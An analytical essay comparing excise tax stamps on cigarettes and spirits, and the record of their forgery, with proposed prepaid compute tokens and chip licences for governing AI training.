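# Prepaid single-use tokens for AI computing and the counterfeiting record of excise stamps

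## How excise stamps work and what a compute token would copy

An excise stamp is a mark on a taxed product, usually tobacco or alcohol, showing that someone has paid or accounted for the excise duty. Duty can make up much of the product's price, and an inspector in a shop has few other quick ways to tell whether it was paid. Some people who work on AI policy have proposed a similar device for computing. A compute token would be a prepaid, single-use digital authorisation for a fixed amount of AI computation or model use. A company would obtain tokens before it trained or ran an AI system, and each token would stop working once the computation it covered was done.

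Criminals forge excise stamps, but whether this suggests that prepaid compute tokens would fail too depends largely on what a forged stamp is worth to the forger. That value varies between schemes. In New York City the stamp is the tax payment, while the United Kingdom's scheme, which ended in 2025, used free stickers.

### A cigarette pack in New York City

A pack of 20 cigarettes bound for a shop in Brooklyn needs a stamp that represents $6.85 in tax. The state tax is $5.35, the highest of any state on 1 July 2026 in the Federation of Tax Administrators' *State Excise Tax Rates on Cigarettes* (2026). The city adds $1.50 and requires a joint stamp for both taxes, according to the City of New York's *Cigarette and other tobacco products tax*.

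In New York, a licensed stamping agent, often a wholesale dealer, has to buy the tax stamp, rather than the cigarette maker or the shop. To get a licence, a dealer needs separate warehousing, as well as supply commitments from at least two manufacturers that together have 40% of the state market, according to the statute on the New York State Senate's *Preparation and sale of stamps; commissions; distributors* page. The state contracts with a printer, and the printed stamps go to an agent bank. Nobody else may sell them without the tax commissioner's written permission, under a regulation that Justia reproduces. The stamping agent orders by telephone or post, and the stamps normally arrive the next business day.

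"Prepaid" is slightly inaccurate even here, though most agents would think of this as paying in advance. The tax department may give an agent 30 days to pay if the agent has lodged a bond or other security. The agent can then sell a pack before paying the state for its stamp, and the security covers the amount owed.

The agent then fixes a stamp to the bottom of each pack and cancels it in ink with the agent's own identification number. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Affixation and cancellation of cigarette stamps* requires both steps before the agent offers the pack for sale. The agent keeps a commission of less than two cents a pack, on a scale that dates from when the state tax was $4.35.

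When the carton reaches the shop, the retailer writes "received" on it with the date and hour. Within 24 hours, and before selling any of the packs, the retailer must open the carton and check the stamp on every one. If a stamp is missing or wrong, the retailer tells the supplier, who has to replace the pack. The New York State Senate's *Imposition of cigarette tax* presumes that all cigarettes in the state are taxable unless the holder proves otherwise. The smoker ultimately pays the tax as part of the price.

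Opening the pack destroys many kinds of cigarette stamp, but a New York stamp is on the bottom and stays whole if the smoker opens the pack at the top. The agent has already cancelled the stamp by then, so it can no longer be used to pay tax. It still serves as evidence that the tax was paid until the pack is thrown away. However, a retailer cannot tell from the cancellation ink whether a stamp was already used on another pack, because every lawful pack carries a cancelled stamp and the ink identifies only the agent.

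### A bottle with a strip over the closure

A customer destroys a strip stamp by opening the bottle. *Excise stamps for spirits of alcoholic beverages and intermediate products*, a page from North Macedonia's Customs Administration, describes how the country uses these stamps on spirits. An importer or the holder of an excise warehouse requests stamps from customs. Each is a self-adhesive strip, 60 millimetres by 15, with a hologram and a serial number. The holder normally fixes it to the bottle in an excise or customs warehouse, placed so that opening the bottle will permanently damage the strip. Customs treats duty as unpaid on any bottle with a missing or damaged stamp, and nobody may sell that bottle.

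Breaking the seal to open the bottle voids the stamp, so no official has to cancel it and nobody can reuse it on another bottle.

In the more elaborate US version, the strip had to break on opening, and a recognisable piece had to stay on the glass until the bottle was empty, so a half-full bottle behind a bar could still show its origin. A 1966 federal circular, *Strip Stamps on Bottled Distilled Spirits*, reminded distillers of these rules. Some had been using poor glue, and their stamps were falling off.

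The American strip stamp was not the tax payment. Distillers paid one cent for each full-size stamp until the start of 1955, when the government began giving them out free, according to the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 55-100* (1955). By 1982 the stamp no longer signified that anyone had paid the tax. GAO's *The Federal Government Can Save $1.7 Million Annually by Eliminating Strip Stamps* recommended dropping it, partly because the public might misread it. Congress ended the stamp requirement effective 1 July 1985, but small containers still needed a closure that breaks on opening, according to the circular *Repeal of Stamp Requirement*.

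### The British stamp that nobody paid for

The United Kingdom went furthest in separating the stamp from the tax payment. *Excise Notice DS5*, the rules for traders from the tax authority, HMRC, covered bottles of 35 centilitres or more holding drinks of at least 30% alcohol. The stamp was a disc 25 millimetres across, and part of it glowed yellow under ultraviolet light. A free-standing stamp had to go on the neck, shoulder or body of the bottle, not on the cork or cap, so opening the bottle left it intact. Traders could instead have the stamp printed into the bottle's label.

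Registration and the stamps were free. A bottle needed a stamp by the time it passed the duty point, when duty falls due. The trader paid the duty separately through the ordinary excise system, so the stamp was not prepaid. It marked goods for the UK market whose duty someone was supposed to account for. Schedule 2A of the *Alcoholic Liquor Duties Act 1979*, as it stood in 2008, let HMRC charge for a stamp up to the full duty on the bottle plus the cost of issue, but HMRC did not use that power.

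According to *HMDS2150*, a page of HMRC staff guidance, the scheme that the government proposed in 2003 involved payment or security for each stamp, but the government changed the plan after lowering its estimate of spirits fraud. The trade had also objected to the cost. One speaker told the UK Parliament in 2004 that producers paid duty when they sold the bottles, so buying stamps at the bottling stage would mean finding the money earlier and paying interest on it. An industry representative later told Whisky Magazine that costs had fallen by about £50 million a year, largely because the government had dropped upfront payment and let producers build the stamp into back labels. The government also limited the scheme to drinks of at least 30% alcohol from 1 February 2006, under an order described in HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Duty Stamps* (2006).

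The cheaper design was less secure. HMRC sent the artwork for label stamps to traders on a CD-ROM, and the traders' own printers produced the labels. The design was meant to be one that most label printers could produce, and they needed no special accreditation. HMRC could tolerate the risk of forgery because its stamp, unlike one that represents several dollars of tax, had no monetary value.

Label stamps were also harder to count than free-standing stamps. Each free-standing stamp had its own number, and traders kept daily records of the numbers they used. A label stamp carried only a reference for its design, and the notice did not require traders to record how many they printed or used. A printer who made a few thousand extra labels would have left no gap in any official series.

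A genuine British stamp also proved less than a genuine New York one, because under the Act it indicated only that duty "has been (or is to be) paid". Traders could apply it at any point between bottling and the duty point, and could move stamped bottles between excise warehouses before paying the duty. HMRC's *HMDS2120* lists two aims for the stamps, which were to make untaxed bottles easy to spot in shops and to make it harder for traders to declare bottles for export and then sell them at home. Exporters therefore had to remove or obliterate the stamps and give HMRC two clear business days' notice. Because the stamps had no monetary value, the scheme relied on penalties to deter fraud, of up to £250 for each unstamped bottle that left a warehouse for the home market.

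The value of a forged stamp depends on whether buying the stamp pays the tax. In New York it does, so an agent with a perfect forgery saves $6.85 on every pack. In the UK, the warehouse still owed duty on each bottle it released, even if the forged stamp was perfect, so the forger also needed a supply of bottles missing from the warehouse's books. A prepaid compute token would resemble the New York stamp, so forgeries of the British stamp are weaker evidence about the token than they first appear.

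### What a compute token would measure

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large set of numbers. Training is the process of adjusting those numbers, through repeated arithmetic on huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Both take place mostly on specialised chips in data centres. The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. (AI companies often charge for inference by the "token", but they mean a text token, the fragment of text in which language models read and write. It has nothing to do with compute tokens.)

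A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). If one compute token covered 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a run at that threshold would use a million tokens. A chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would use one token in about 28 hours, and 100,000 such chips at full speed would finish the run in under twelve days, using ten tokens each. A million is small compared with the output of a cigarette factory, which suggests that an issuer could track every token individually.

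A stamp relies on special paper and ink, while a token would rely on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. In a toy example, the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the message 4, the issuer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a chip that has only the public key cubes the signature, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the chip accepts it. If someone had changed the message to 5 and kept the old signature, the remainder would still have been 4, and the chip would have rejected the message.

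Anyone can break the toy example, because 33 is 3 times 11 and those factors give away the secret key. Real keys of this type have more than 600 digits and are secure only as long as nobody can factor them. The message would be something like "licence 12, chip 4471, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP", which the issuer's computer first reduces to a single number.

A signature shows who made a token, but it can't distinguish a copy from the original because both carry the same valid signature. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a fresh random number and sends it with its request, and the issuer includes that number in the token before signing. The chip accepts only a token containing that number and then discards the number, so neither the used token nor a copy of it will work again.

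Copying a paper stamp is forgery, and it takes equipment and some skill. A compute token would be a signed file, which anyone can copy perfectly for free. Because the issuer did make the contents, using the copy would be an attempt at reuse rather than forgery. A token scheme with sound keys would leave little opportunity for forgery, but it would have to guard every token against reuse.

The table compares the two stamp cycles with that of a chip licence, a compute token that an AI chip itself checks and uses up.

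| Step | New York City cigarette pack | Bottle with a strip (North Macedonia) | Chip licence, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | A licensed agent buys a $6.85 joint stamp from the agent bank, sometimes on credit | A warehouse holder or importer requests the strip from customs | The chip's operator obtains a signed licence from a licence provider |
| Attach | The agent fixes the stamp to the bottom of the pack and cancels it in ink | The holder sticks the strip where opening will damage it | The provider writes the chip's identity number into the licence |
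| Check | The retailer looks at every pack within 24 hours | Anyone can see whether the strip is whole | The chip checks the signature before it does the work |
| Destroy | Nothing tears; the stamp leaves with the empty pack | The customer breaks the strip on opening the bottle | The chip uses up the allowance and then rejects the old licence |
| Count | The tax department can compare the printer's and bank's figures with the revenue | Customs can use the serial numbers | A meter on the chip counts operations; the provider counts licences |

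The largest difference is in the checking row. A busy or dishonest retailer can skip the inspection, whereas a chip would carry it out every time. But the chip sits in the building of the company whose computing it is supposed to limit, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that users could be the attackers.

### Who has proposed compute tokens

Most of the written proposals concern chip licences. O'Gara and colleagues credit Gabriel Kulp and co-authors with proposing licensing as a tool of AI governance in 2024, and James Petrie with a detailed design the same year. In O'Gara and colleagues' own outline, a licence unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another. A forum post, *Crypto-fed Computation*, sketches a looser variant in which a chip must "burn" digital coins before each batch of work by sending them to an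 address from which nobody can recover them. The post leaves open whether the chip could reliably distinguish a real burn from a faked one. A model provider's server would check a different kind of compute token, the access token, before answering a request.

Payment is the least developed part of these proposals. They are mainly meant to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful, show regulators how much computation is going on, and provide a way to stop it. O'Gara and colleagues treat how to issue licences as mainly a policy question and leave it open. A government could sell them, ration them or give them away.

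They describe research on AI licensing in hardware as nascent. Their example of a licensing system already in use is Intel On Demand, a commercial service through which customers buy licences that unlock certain chip functions. They name no government that sells compute tokens, and none appears to have begun by December 2026. There is therefore hardly any record of tokens to compare with the long record of stamp failures.

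### Five ways to lose the revenue

Forgery is only one entry in the stamp record. A stamp system can lose revenue in five ways:

- Forgery: someone makes a stamp that the issuer never made.
- Misissue: the issuer's own staff, printer or machines turn out working stamps outside the official count.
- Reuse: someone takes a genuine stamp off an empty pack or bottle and puts it on a full one.
- A stamp from a low-tax place: a dealer buys packs in Virginia, where the state tax is 60 cents, and sells them in New York City.
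- No stamp: the goods reach the customer without any mark at all.

With compute tokens, the loss might be uncounted computation, whether or not money is also lost. Each of the five still has a possible counterpart.

Official records do not always distinguish forged stamps from genuine out-of-state stamps or missing ones. New York law makes it a felony to counterfeit a stamp or to own a device for doing so. Its separate offences of possessing and selling untaxed cigarettes cover packs that are "unstamped or unlawfully stamped", according to the New York State Senate's *Cigarette and tobacco products tax*. Packs seized in Brooklyn under those offences might have forged joint stamps, genuine Virginia stamps or no stamps, so the number of forgeries is unknown until someone examines the packs.

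## How often stamps are forged, and what better stamps changed

Most of the evidence on how often criminals forge stamps comes from New York City, where researchers have picked empty cigarette packs off the pavement, bought full ones in shops and tested the stamps. Among the littered packs that escaped the city's tax, a minority had forged stamps, and most of the others had a genuine stamp from another state or no stamp. Forged stamps were on most of the untaxed packs bought in licensed shops.

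### Testing stamps in New York

In March 2011 researchers collected 497 discarded cigarette packs from the pavements of 30 census tracts in the South Bronx. They chose this poor part of the city because they expected an exceptionally large black market there. New York puts its stamp on the cellophane wrapper, which 329 of the packs still had. Investigators at the state tax department then examined the New York stamps with forensic tools.

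*The illegal cigarette market in a socioeconomically deprived inner-city area* (2013) weighted the packs to represent the whole South Bronx and estimated that 15.9% had a forged stamp and 42% had no stamp. Another 15.8% had a stamp from a different state, mostly Virginia or New Jersey. Only 19.4% had the genuine joint stamp for state and city tax. An estimated 76.2% had escaped the combined tax. Forgeries made up about 21% of those packs, but more than two in five of the packs with an apparent New York stamp.

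In spring and autumn 2014, researchers bought 830 packs from licensed tobacco retailers in 92 randomly selected neighbourhoods across the city. Of these, about 88 (10.6%) had a forged stamp and about 37 had a stamp from another state. Forgeries were therefore about 70% of the 125 illegal packs, compared with about a fifth in the South Bronx litter. The researchers bought at least one illegal pack in 70% of the neighbourhoods, mostly from independent shops.

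The likely reason is that a licensed shop has more use for a forged stamp than a street seller does. A Virginia stamp reveals the smuggling to any inspector who turns the pack over. A decent forgery of the joint stamp passes a casual check, and the shop can charge the full taxed price and keep the difference. A street seller has no licence to lose, and the customers already know why the cigarettes are cheap. This suggests that people forge stamps mainly where someone will check them, though it is only an inference, because the two surveys covered different areas in different years.

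The forgers were also improving. For *Innovations in counterfeiting tax stamps* (2019), Kurti, von Lampe and colleagues collected 2,357 packs from 114 randomly selected areas across the city in 2016. They tested 449 joint stamps with an ultraviolet lamp, a microscope and a reader from the stamp's manufacturer that detects a hidden marker substance, and identified 102 (23%) as forgeries. The genuine stamp has a watermark that glows under ultraviolet light. Fifty-eight of the forgeries had a close imitation of it, so an inspector with only a lamp might have accepted more than half of all the forgeries. The researchers needed the microscope to see that the lettering had the wrong font and orientation. They suspect that forgers were simply buying fluorescent ink, which is on general sale.

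Forgeries made up at least 4.3% of all the packs in 2016 (102 of 2,357). The true share could be higher because the 449 joint stamps tested may not have been all those in the collection, and the rest could have included more forgeries. If a third of the packs had lost their wrappers, as in the South Bronx, the minimum among packs that could still show a stamp would be about 6.5%. Forgeries were also at least 5% of the packs that escaped the tax.

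The most recent survey cannot update these figures. In February 2024, researchers picked up 252 packs in 30 census tracts across the five boroughs, and only 16.6% had the proper city stamp, according to Rutgers' *Why Cheap Cigarettes From Other States Are a Costly Problem*. Georgia's stamp was on 27.8% of the packs and Virginia's on 20.6%, while 20.2% had no stamp. *Cigarette trafficking in New York City* (2025) says the researchers read each stamp, or noted its absence, to find out which state the pack came from. It mentions no test for forgery, so some of the 16.6% may be fakes. If 23% of the city stamps were still forged, forgeries would be just under 4% of all the packs and a little over 4% of those that escaped the tax.

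| Survey | Packs | Forged, as a share of all packs | Forged, as a share of packs that escaped the city's tax | Forged, as a share of New York stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Bronx litter, 2011 | 497 (329 with wrappers) | 15.9% | 21% | 42% |
| Licensed shops, 2014 | 830 | 10.6% | 70% | About 11% |
| Citywide litter, 2016 | 2,357 (449 stamps tested) | At least 4.3% | At least 5% | 23% |
| Citywide litter, 2024 | 252 | No sign of a test | No sign of a test | No sign of a test |

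The cigarettes inside these packs are mostly real, at least for one leading brand. Kurti, He and colleagues (2018), in *Presence of Counterfeit Marlboro Gold Packs in Licensed Retail Stores*, examined the packaging of 1,021 packs of Marlboro Gold from licensed New York shops and found only five with any feature typical of a counterfeit. Faking the stamp is worth several dollars a pack, and the forger doesn't have to make cigarettes.

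Forensic tests would also fail to catch extra stamps that the official supplier made without recording them, as Indian investigators allege happened with liquor holograms in Chhattisgarh, or genuine stamps reused from old packs. The figures above therefore cover only forged stamps, and some of the stamps counted as genuine may have brought in no tax.

### Genuine stamps from cheaper states

Georgia's tax is lower than Virginia's, at 37 cents a pack. A smuggler who buys in either state pays over $6 a pack less in tax than in New York City without forging anything, and the stamp is valid in the state where the pack was bought. Kevin Schroth, who led the 2024 survey, described this to Rutgers as "arbitrage." North Carolina charges 45 cents and does not use stamps, so packs from there arrive without one.

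These smugglers can change supplier quickly. After New York State raised its cigarette tax in June 2008, the share of littered packs in the city without a stamp rose from 15% to 24%, according to Chernick (2014). Many of the unstamped packs came from Native American reservations. The state was not collecting its tax, which was $4.35 a pack by 2010, on cigarettes that wholesalers shipped there. Untaxed reservation purchases had reached 36% of all cigarette sales in the state. Much of this trade went through a few licensed businesses. Ten of the state's 80 stamping agents sold more than 122 million untaxed cartons to reservations between January 2006 and August 2009.

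In June 2011 the state began collecting the tax from the wholesalers. When researchers repeated the litter survey in the South Bronx, packs without a stamp had fallen from 42% to 6.2%, while packs with out-of-state stamps had risen from 18.3% (on a slightly broader count than the 15.8% above) to 66.3%. The state had closed the route that supplied the unstamped packs, but the share of packs with the genuine joint stamp, which shows that the city's tax was paid, had not changed.

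Unstamped packs nearly disappeared under the new rule, but the loss moved to a place the rule did not reach. This is probably the most important result in the New York record for anyone designing a compute token, because a company might similarly avoid buying tokens, without forging any, by renting chips in a country that does not require them.

Chicago shows the same pattern as New York. In July 2007 David Merriman, an economist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had teams collect littered cigarette packs in 100 Chicago neighbourhoods and nearby areas. He concluded that the city collected no tax on 75% of the cigarettes smoked there, according to the university's release on Newswise. State and local taxes were $4.05 a pack in Chicago and $1.37 outside the surrounding county. That $2.68 difference made a pack almost 60% less likely to have a Chicago stamp, but each mile between the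 neighbourhood and the cheaper source made a Chicago stamp about 1% more likely.

### What litter and shop purchases can show

Littered packs have a great advantage over interviews because the packs themselves are evidence of what people smoked. Smokers may not admit to buying untaxed cigarettes, and they may not know they have done so, since a customer can pay full price for a pack with a forged stamp.

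Smokers who litter may not represent all smokers. "Litterers may be disproportionately scofflaws," Merriman conceded, and people who smoke only at home may be more law-abiding. He tried to check this with a separate survey of properly discarded packs, which suggested that his sample of 1,000 littered packs was representative of Chicago in 2007. The same may not be true in other cities.

A pack with the wrong stamp is also not always evidence of a crime, since a visitor from Virginia may have dropped it. For *Cigarette trafficking in five northeastern US cities* (2014), Davis, Grimshaw and colleagues collected 1,439 packs in Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Providence and Washington. They found that 58.7% lacked a proper local stamp, but attributed only 30.5% to 42.1% of the packs to trafficking. The range is wide because it depends on judgements about how the packs travelled, which cannot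 be determined from the stamp alone.

Some of the samples are also small. The 16.6% figure for 2024 represents about 42 of 252 packs. If those 252 were a simple random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 21%. The uncertainty is wider than that because packs from the same few streets tend to resemble one another. The fall from 39.3% in 2011 is too large to be explained by sampling error, though sampling error might explain the fall from 23.7% in 2015.

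Buying packs in shops avoids several of these problems, because the researcher knows who sold each pack, on what day and under which licence. But the method leaves out everything that people buy on the street, online or across a state line, so it will make forgery look more important than it is in the whole market. Litter mixes packs from all these sources, so it is little use for studying any one of them. Shop samples are better for studying, for example, the quality of forgeries that get past inspectors.

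Seizures are a poor guide to how often stamps are forged or what better stamps changed. A New York task force found nearly 130,000 forged stamps in 2016 and made 100 arrests. At that year's joint tax rate of $5.85 per stamp, those stamps could have been used to evade at most about $760,000 in tax. The number seized depends on where officers looked that year, and there is no way to tell what fraction of the forgeries they found.

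### Why people distrust the tobacco companies' figures

By far the largest set of discarded packs belongs to Altria, the cigarette company that owns Philip Morris USA. Altria paid for 23 collections in ten US cities between 2010 and 2014, and the contractor examined the packs jointly with an Altria subsidiary. Aziani, Kulick and colleagues (2017) analysed the resulting 106,500 packs in *Empty Discarded Pack Data and the Prevalence of Illicit Trade in Cigarettes*, with funding that also came from Altria, through a consultancy. They state that neither funder had editorial control.

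Cigarette companies have a reason to want high estimates of illicit trade. Aziani and colleagues themselves note that illicit trade may discourage politicians from raising tobacco taxes, and a large published estimate could have the same effect. Critics also object that the company helped decide which packs looked suspicious.

The raw counts hold up fairly well, however. As many as 74% of packs in the company's New York collections had avoided the city's tax. Farley, Jasek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes to the littered cigarette pack environment in New York City*, got a similar result from their own litter surveys, in which the share of packs without the proper stamp rose from 60.7% in 2011 to 76.3% in 2015. Estimates of how many packs were illicit depend much more on assumptions. Aziani and colleagues give three estimates for New York from the same data: 14% if only packs with clear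 signs of illegality are counted, 39% under broader assumptions about smuggling between states, and 58% under the most aggressive assumptions.

The industry's figures for forged stamps are, if anything, low. The *DC Discarded Pack Study*, Altria's survey of Washington in early 2024, put forged stamps at 2.9%. Among packs with an identifiable tax stamp, 86% had been taxed outside the District. Washington's tax was $4.50 a pack, while neighboring Virginia's was low.

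In 2003 a tobacco-control centre at the University of California, San Francisco, estimated that smuggling cost California between $7 million and $45 million a year. The state's tax agency put total cigarette tax evasion at $292 million. The agency complained that the centre had left out evasion by retailers, while the centre objected to the agency's inspections of small shops where illegal sales were most likely. The California State Auditor reviewed both estimates in *Board of Equalization* (2006) and concluded that the true figure was probably between them.

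### California's encrypted stamp

California provides the best test of whether a stamp that is harder to copy reduces forgery. The law required the State Board of Equalization, which then collected the tax, to replace its cigarette stamp by January 2005 with one that a scanner could read. The new stamp had to contain encrypted information, including the name and address of the distributor who fixed it to the pack. It also has a digital signature, as a compute token would. An inspector with a handheld scanner can immediately tell a real stamp from a forgery that looks identical.

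Inspectors then found far fewer forgeries. They seized cigarettes with forged stamps in 869 inspections in the financial year 2004–05, but in only 49 in 2008–09, a drop of 94%, and the number stayed low, according to the California State Auditor's *State Board of Equalization* (2016). The board carried out about 10,000 inspections each year, so the rate fell from nearly 9% of inspections to about 0.5%.

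The new stamp's effect is hard to isolate because California had begun licensing cigarette sellers a year earlier. From January 2004, every shop that sold cigarettes needed a licence and could buy only from other licensed businesses. The board also hired staff and began annual inspections. The share of inspected shops selling packs with forged stamps fell from about 25% before the licensing law to 9% in 2004–05. Most of that first drop probably came from licensing and inspection, because the new stamp was in use for only the second half of that year. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because inspectors concentrated on big cities and did not visit the major grocery chains.

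The second drop, from 869 to 49, is better evidence of the stamp's effect, because the number of inspections did not change. But shops were also learning what happened to those that inspectors caught. The auditor's records also show that seizures fell for packs with no stamp or with another state's stamp, such as Nevada's. Encryption does not make those packs harder to sell, so licensing and inspection must have contributed to that decline, and presumably to some of the decline in forgeries.

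Revenue figures provide a second, rough estimate of the stamp's effect. California's cigarette tax receipts had been falling as people quit smoking, so the auditor compared actual receipts with those expected from a 3% annual decline. In 2004, with licensing but no new stamp, the state took in about $27 million more than expected, after adjusting for a late payment by a bankrupt distributor. In 2005, with both in place, the excess was nearly $73 million. The $46 million difference overstates the stamp's effect, because licensing was also in its second year and inspectors had had time to reach more shops. The California State Auditor wrote in 2006 that neither it nor the board could separate the two effects in the 2005 figure.

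I'd put the stamp's contribution

 somewhere short of the full 94%, then, though still large. Forgers kept working through the first year of inspections, and mostly stopped after inspectors had scanners.

The signature itself seems to have been secure, since the board told the California State Auditor that nobody had successfully counterfeited it in more than ten years of use. The few fakes that inspectors found imitated the stamp's appearance and failed the scan. This is encouraging for compute tokens, but inspectors can count only the forgeries that their scanners reject, so an exact copy of a genuine stamp's code might go uncounted. In 2010 the board introduced a new version with a serial number, more encrypted information and ink that shifts colour, which makes copying the whole stamp harder. A spokeswoman said the encrypted stamp "can't be copied", according to the Los Angeles Times'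 *State unveils high tech cigarette tax stamp* (2010).

She also said cigarette tax evasion was still costing the state $182 million a year. The board estimated evasion on all tobacco products at $276 million in 2005–06 and $214 million in 2012–13, according to a release on SCVNews. That is a fall of 22% over a period in which forged stamps almost vanished from inspectors' reports. The comparison is rough, because the totals include chewing tobacco and other products that the encrypted stamp did not cover. Even so, forgery can't have caused most of the remaining loss. The auditor thought the stamp would not deter evasion by itself, since without inspections a shop could sell untaxed packs with little fear of being caught.

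Few other states followed. At the start of 2014, 47 states and Washington, DC, required cigarette stamps, but only four states had authorised encrypted ones and three (California, Massachusetts and Michigan) were using them, according to Chriqui, DeLong and colleagues (2015), in *Use of Tobacco Tax Stamps to Prevent and Reduce Illicit Tobacco Trade*. Officials in Arizona and Texas told California's auditor that they saw little forgery. Those in New York and Oregon said encryption and new equipment cost too much.

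New York's objection is surprising. California's encrypted stamp cost about one cent per taxed pack in 2014–15, when it accounted for more than a third of a $22.4 million programme. New York City and State's joint stamp was worth $5.85, so preventing one forgery in about 600 packs would have recovered a cent a pack. But this assumes that the smoker would buy a taxed pack instead. If the shop replaced its forged packs with Virginia ones, the better stamp would bring in no extra tax. California's result may not carry over to New York either, because a forger in California was saving only 87 cents a pack.

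### Kenya and the Philippines

There is much less evidence from elsewhere. Kenya's serialised stamps and the newer Philippine stamps do not appear to have had an independent before-and-after evaluation comparable to California's audits, so it is unclear whether they reduced forgery.

Forgers in Kenya apparently still find it worthwhile to counterfeit excise stamps. In September 2026, local police and officers from NACADA, the national agency against alcohol and drug abuse, raided a compound in Meru County, where they arrested three people and seized thousands of bottles of suspected counterfeit alcohol and more than 900 packets of smuggled cigarettes. The spirits had counterfeit excise stamps, according to allAfrica's *NACADA Seizes Counterfeit Alcohol and Uncustomed Cigarettes in Meru County, Three Arrested* (2026). Officers had watched the compound for weeks, and the agency credited tips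 from the public.

One raid is not enough to estimate the rate of forgery, but it suggests a second motive besides hiding unpaid tax. If the drink itself is fake, a stamp on the bottle helps persuade the buyer that it is safe. A compute token would have no such value to a customer, who can see whether a model works.

Better stamps and tougher enforcement have made no obvious difference to the illegal share of the world's cigarette market. That share has stayed at about 10% of consumption for the past 25 years, according to *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*. Many countries raised their taxes over that time, which makes smuggling more profitable, so the share might have grown without the enforcement.

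### Following a pack from factory to shop

An inspector can check whether an encrypted stamp is genuine, but the stamp does not necessarily show how a Georgia pack got to Brooklyn. Track and trace is meant to show this by giving every pack a unique number and recording each transfer from manufacturer to distributor to retailer.

Scanning every pack at every stage would be slow, so the factory links the numbers. It records which packs are in a carton, which cartons are in a case and which cases are on a pallet. The industry's *Glossary of Tax Stamps* calls this aggregation. A warehouse can then scan the number on a pallet, and the database records the movement of every pack on it. When the warehouse splits the pallet, it scans the cases.

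Suppose an inspector in Brooklyn scans a pack and the last entry in its record is a delivery to a shop in Georgia. The stamp is genuine, but the record shows where the pack left the legal market. A hundred such packs from the same shop would give investigators a good reason to visit it. The system would also help detect forgeries, because an invented number would have no history and a copied one would appear in two places at once.

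The record ends at the shop, since nobody registers the name of a customer who pays cash. A dishonest dealer could also enter a bulk sale to smugglers as ordinary retail trade. The record would also omit packs from factories outside the system. This omission matters in New York, where Farley and colleagues reported that the share of packs with a foreign or unidentifiable stamp rose from 11.6% in 2011 to 31.4% in 2015.

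Congress authorised a national track-and-trace system in 2009. Schroth considers it the most promising remedy for New York's smuggling and thinks it could also reveal where unstamped packs come from, because the manufacturer, rather than a state, would supply each pack's number. Davis and colleagues called for such a system in 2014, and Chriqui and colleagues listed track and trace among the measures needed alongside stamps. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates tobacco, would first have to write the rules, and it had not done so when Schroth's team published its survey in 2025.

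## Deciding whether to use tokens and what one token pays for

A government could charge for AI computing, or limit it, by giving each AI company an ordinary tax account instead of using tokens. The company would meter its own computing, file a return and pay what it owed, and auditors would compare the return with the company's electricity bills, cloud invoices and chip purchases.

That method works badly for cigarettes because no state can audit every corner shop's books, so inspectors check stamps instead. The developers of the largest AI models are much easier to find. Only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

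Outsiders can even estimate how much computing these companies use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, based partly on their financial filings and statements about electrical power. Its central estimates run from the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure could be wrong by nearly 30% either way, and Google DeepMind's by more, but a tax auditor with the power to demand records should be able to make more accurate estimates.

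*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments know how to audit them. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which a utility meter can measure. They also warn that companies may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest, which tokens would not prevent either.

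The number of payers may grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But one company can train several models, and even 200 taxpayers would be a small caseload for a tax office.

The case for tokens is that they could block forbidden computing in advance, while a tax return reports it only afterwards. If a developer trains a model that the government would have forbidden, an auditor may not find out until months later, and a fine will not undo the training. A chip that needs a licence would not do the work without one. It would not need an internet connection, because it checks the licence's signature itself. An operator could carry the chip's request out of a sealed data centre on a memory stick and bring the licence back the same way. Tokens would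 also restrict smuggled chips, whose owners are unlikely to open a tax account.

A charge is also harder to evade when companies must buy permission in advance. In a scenario by Larsen and colleagues, governments cap the production of computing hardware and robots and auction permits to build them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) says evasion would be relatively hard because companies would have to buy the permits before building anything.

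A deposit would be a compromise. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggests that a company could pay one before training and get part of it back if the model turned out to be efficient. A deposit against the final tax bill would protect revenue much as a stamping agent's bond does in New York, with no change to the chips, but it would not stop a forbidden run. If the aim is only to collect money from a few large developers, an account, perhaps with a deposit, looks like the better choice.

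### Why Britain gave up its alcohol stamp

The United Kingdom already had duty accounts when it introduced its alcohol stamp in 2006, and it kept them when it ended the stamp on 1 May 2025. HMRC's *End of the Alcohol Duty Stamps Scheme* (2024) forecast that the change would have a negligible effect on revenue in every year to 2029–30 and would save businesses £6.9 million a year. About 3,500 producers and importers were affected, so the expected saving averaged just under £2,000 a year each. HMRC called the scheme a "diminishing part" of its work against evasion.

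No other mark replaced the stamp. HMRC's *Ending the Alcohol Duty Stamp Scheme* (2025) told traders to keep checking that their suppliers were on the register of approved wholesalers. Buying from an unregistered wholesaler can still lead to criminal penalties.

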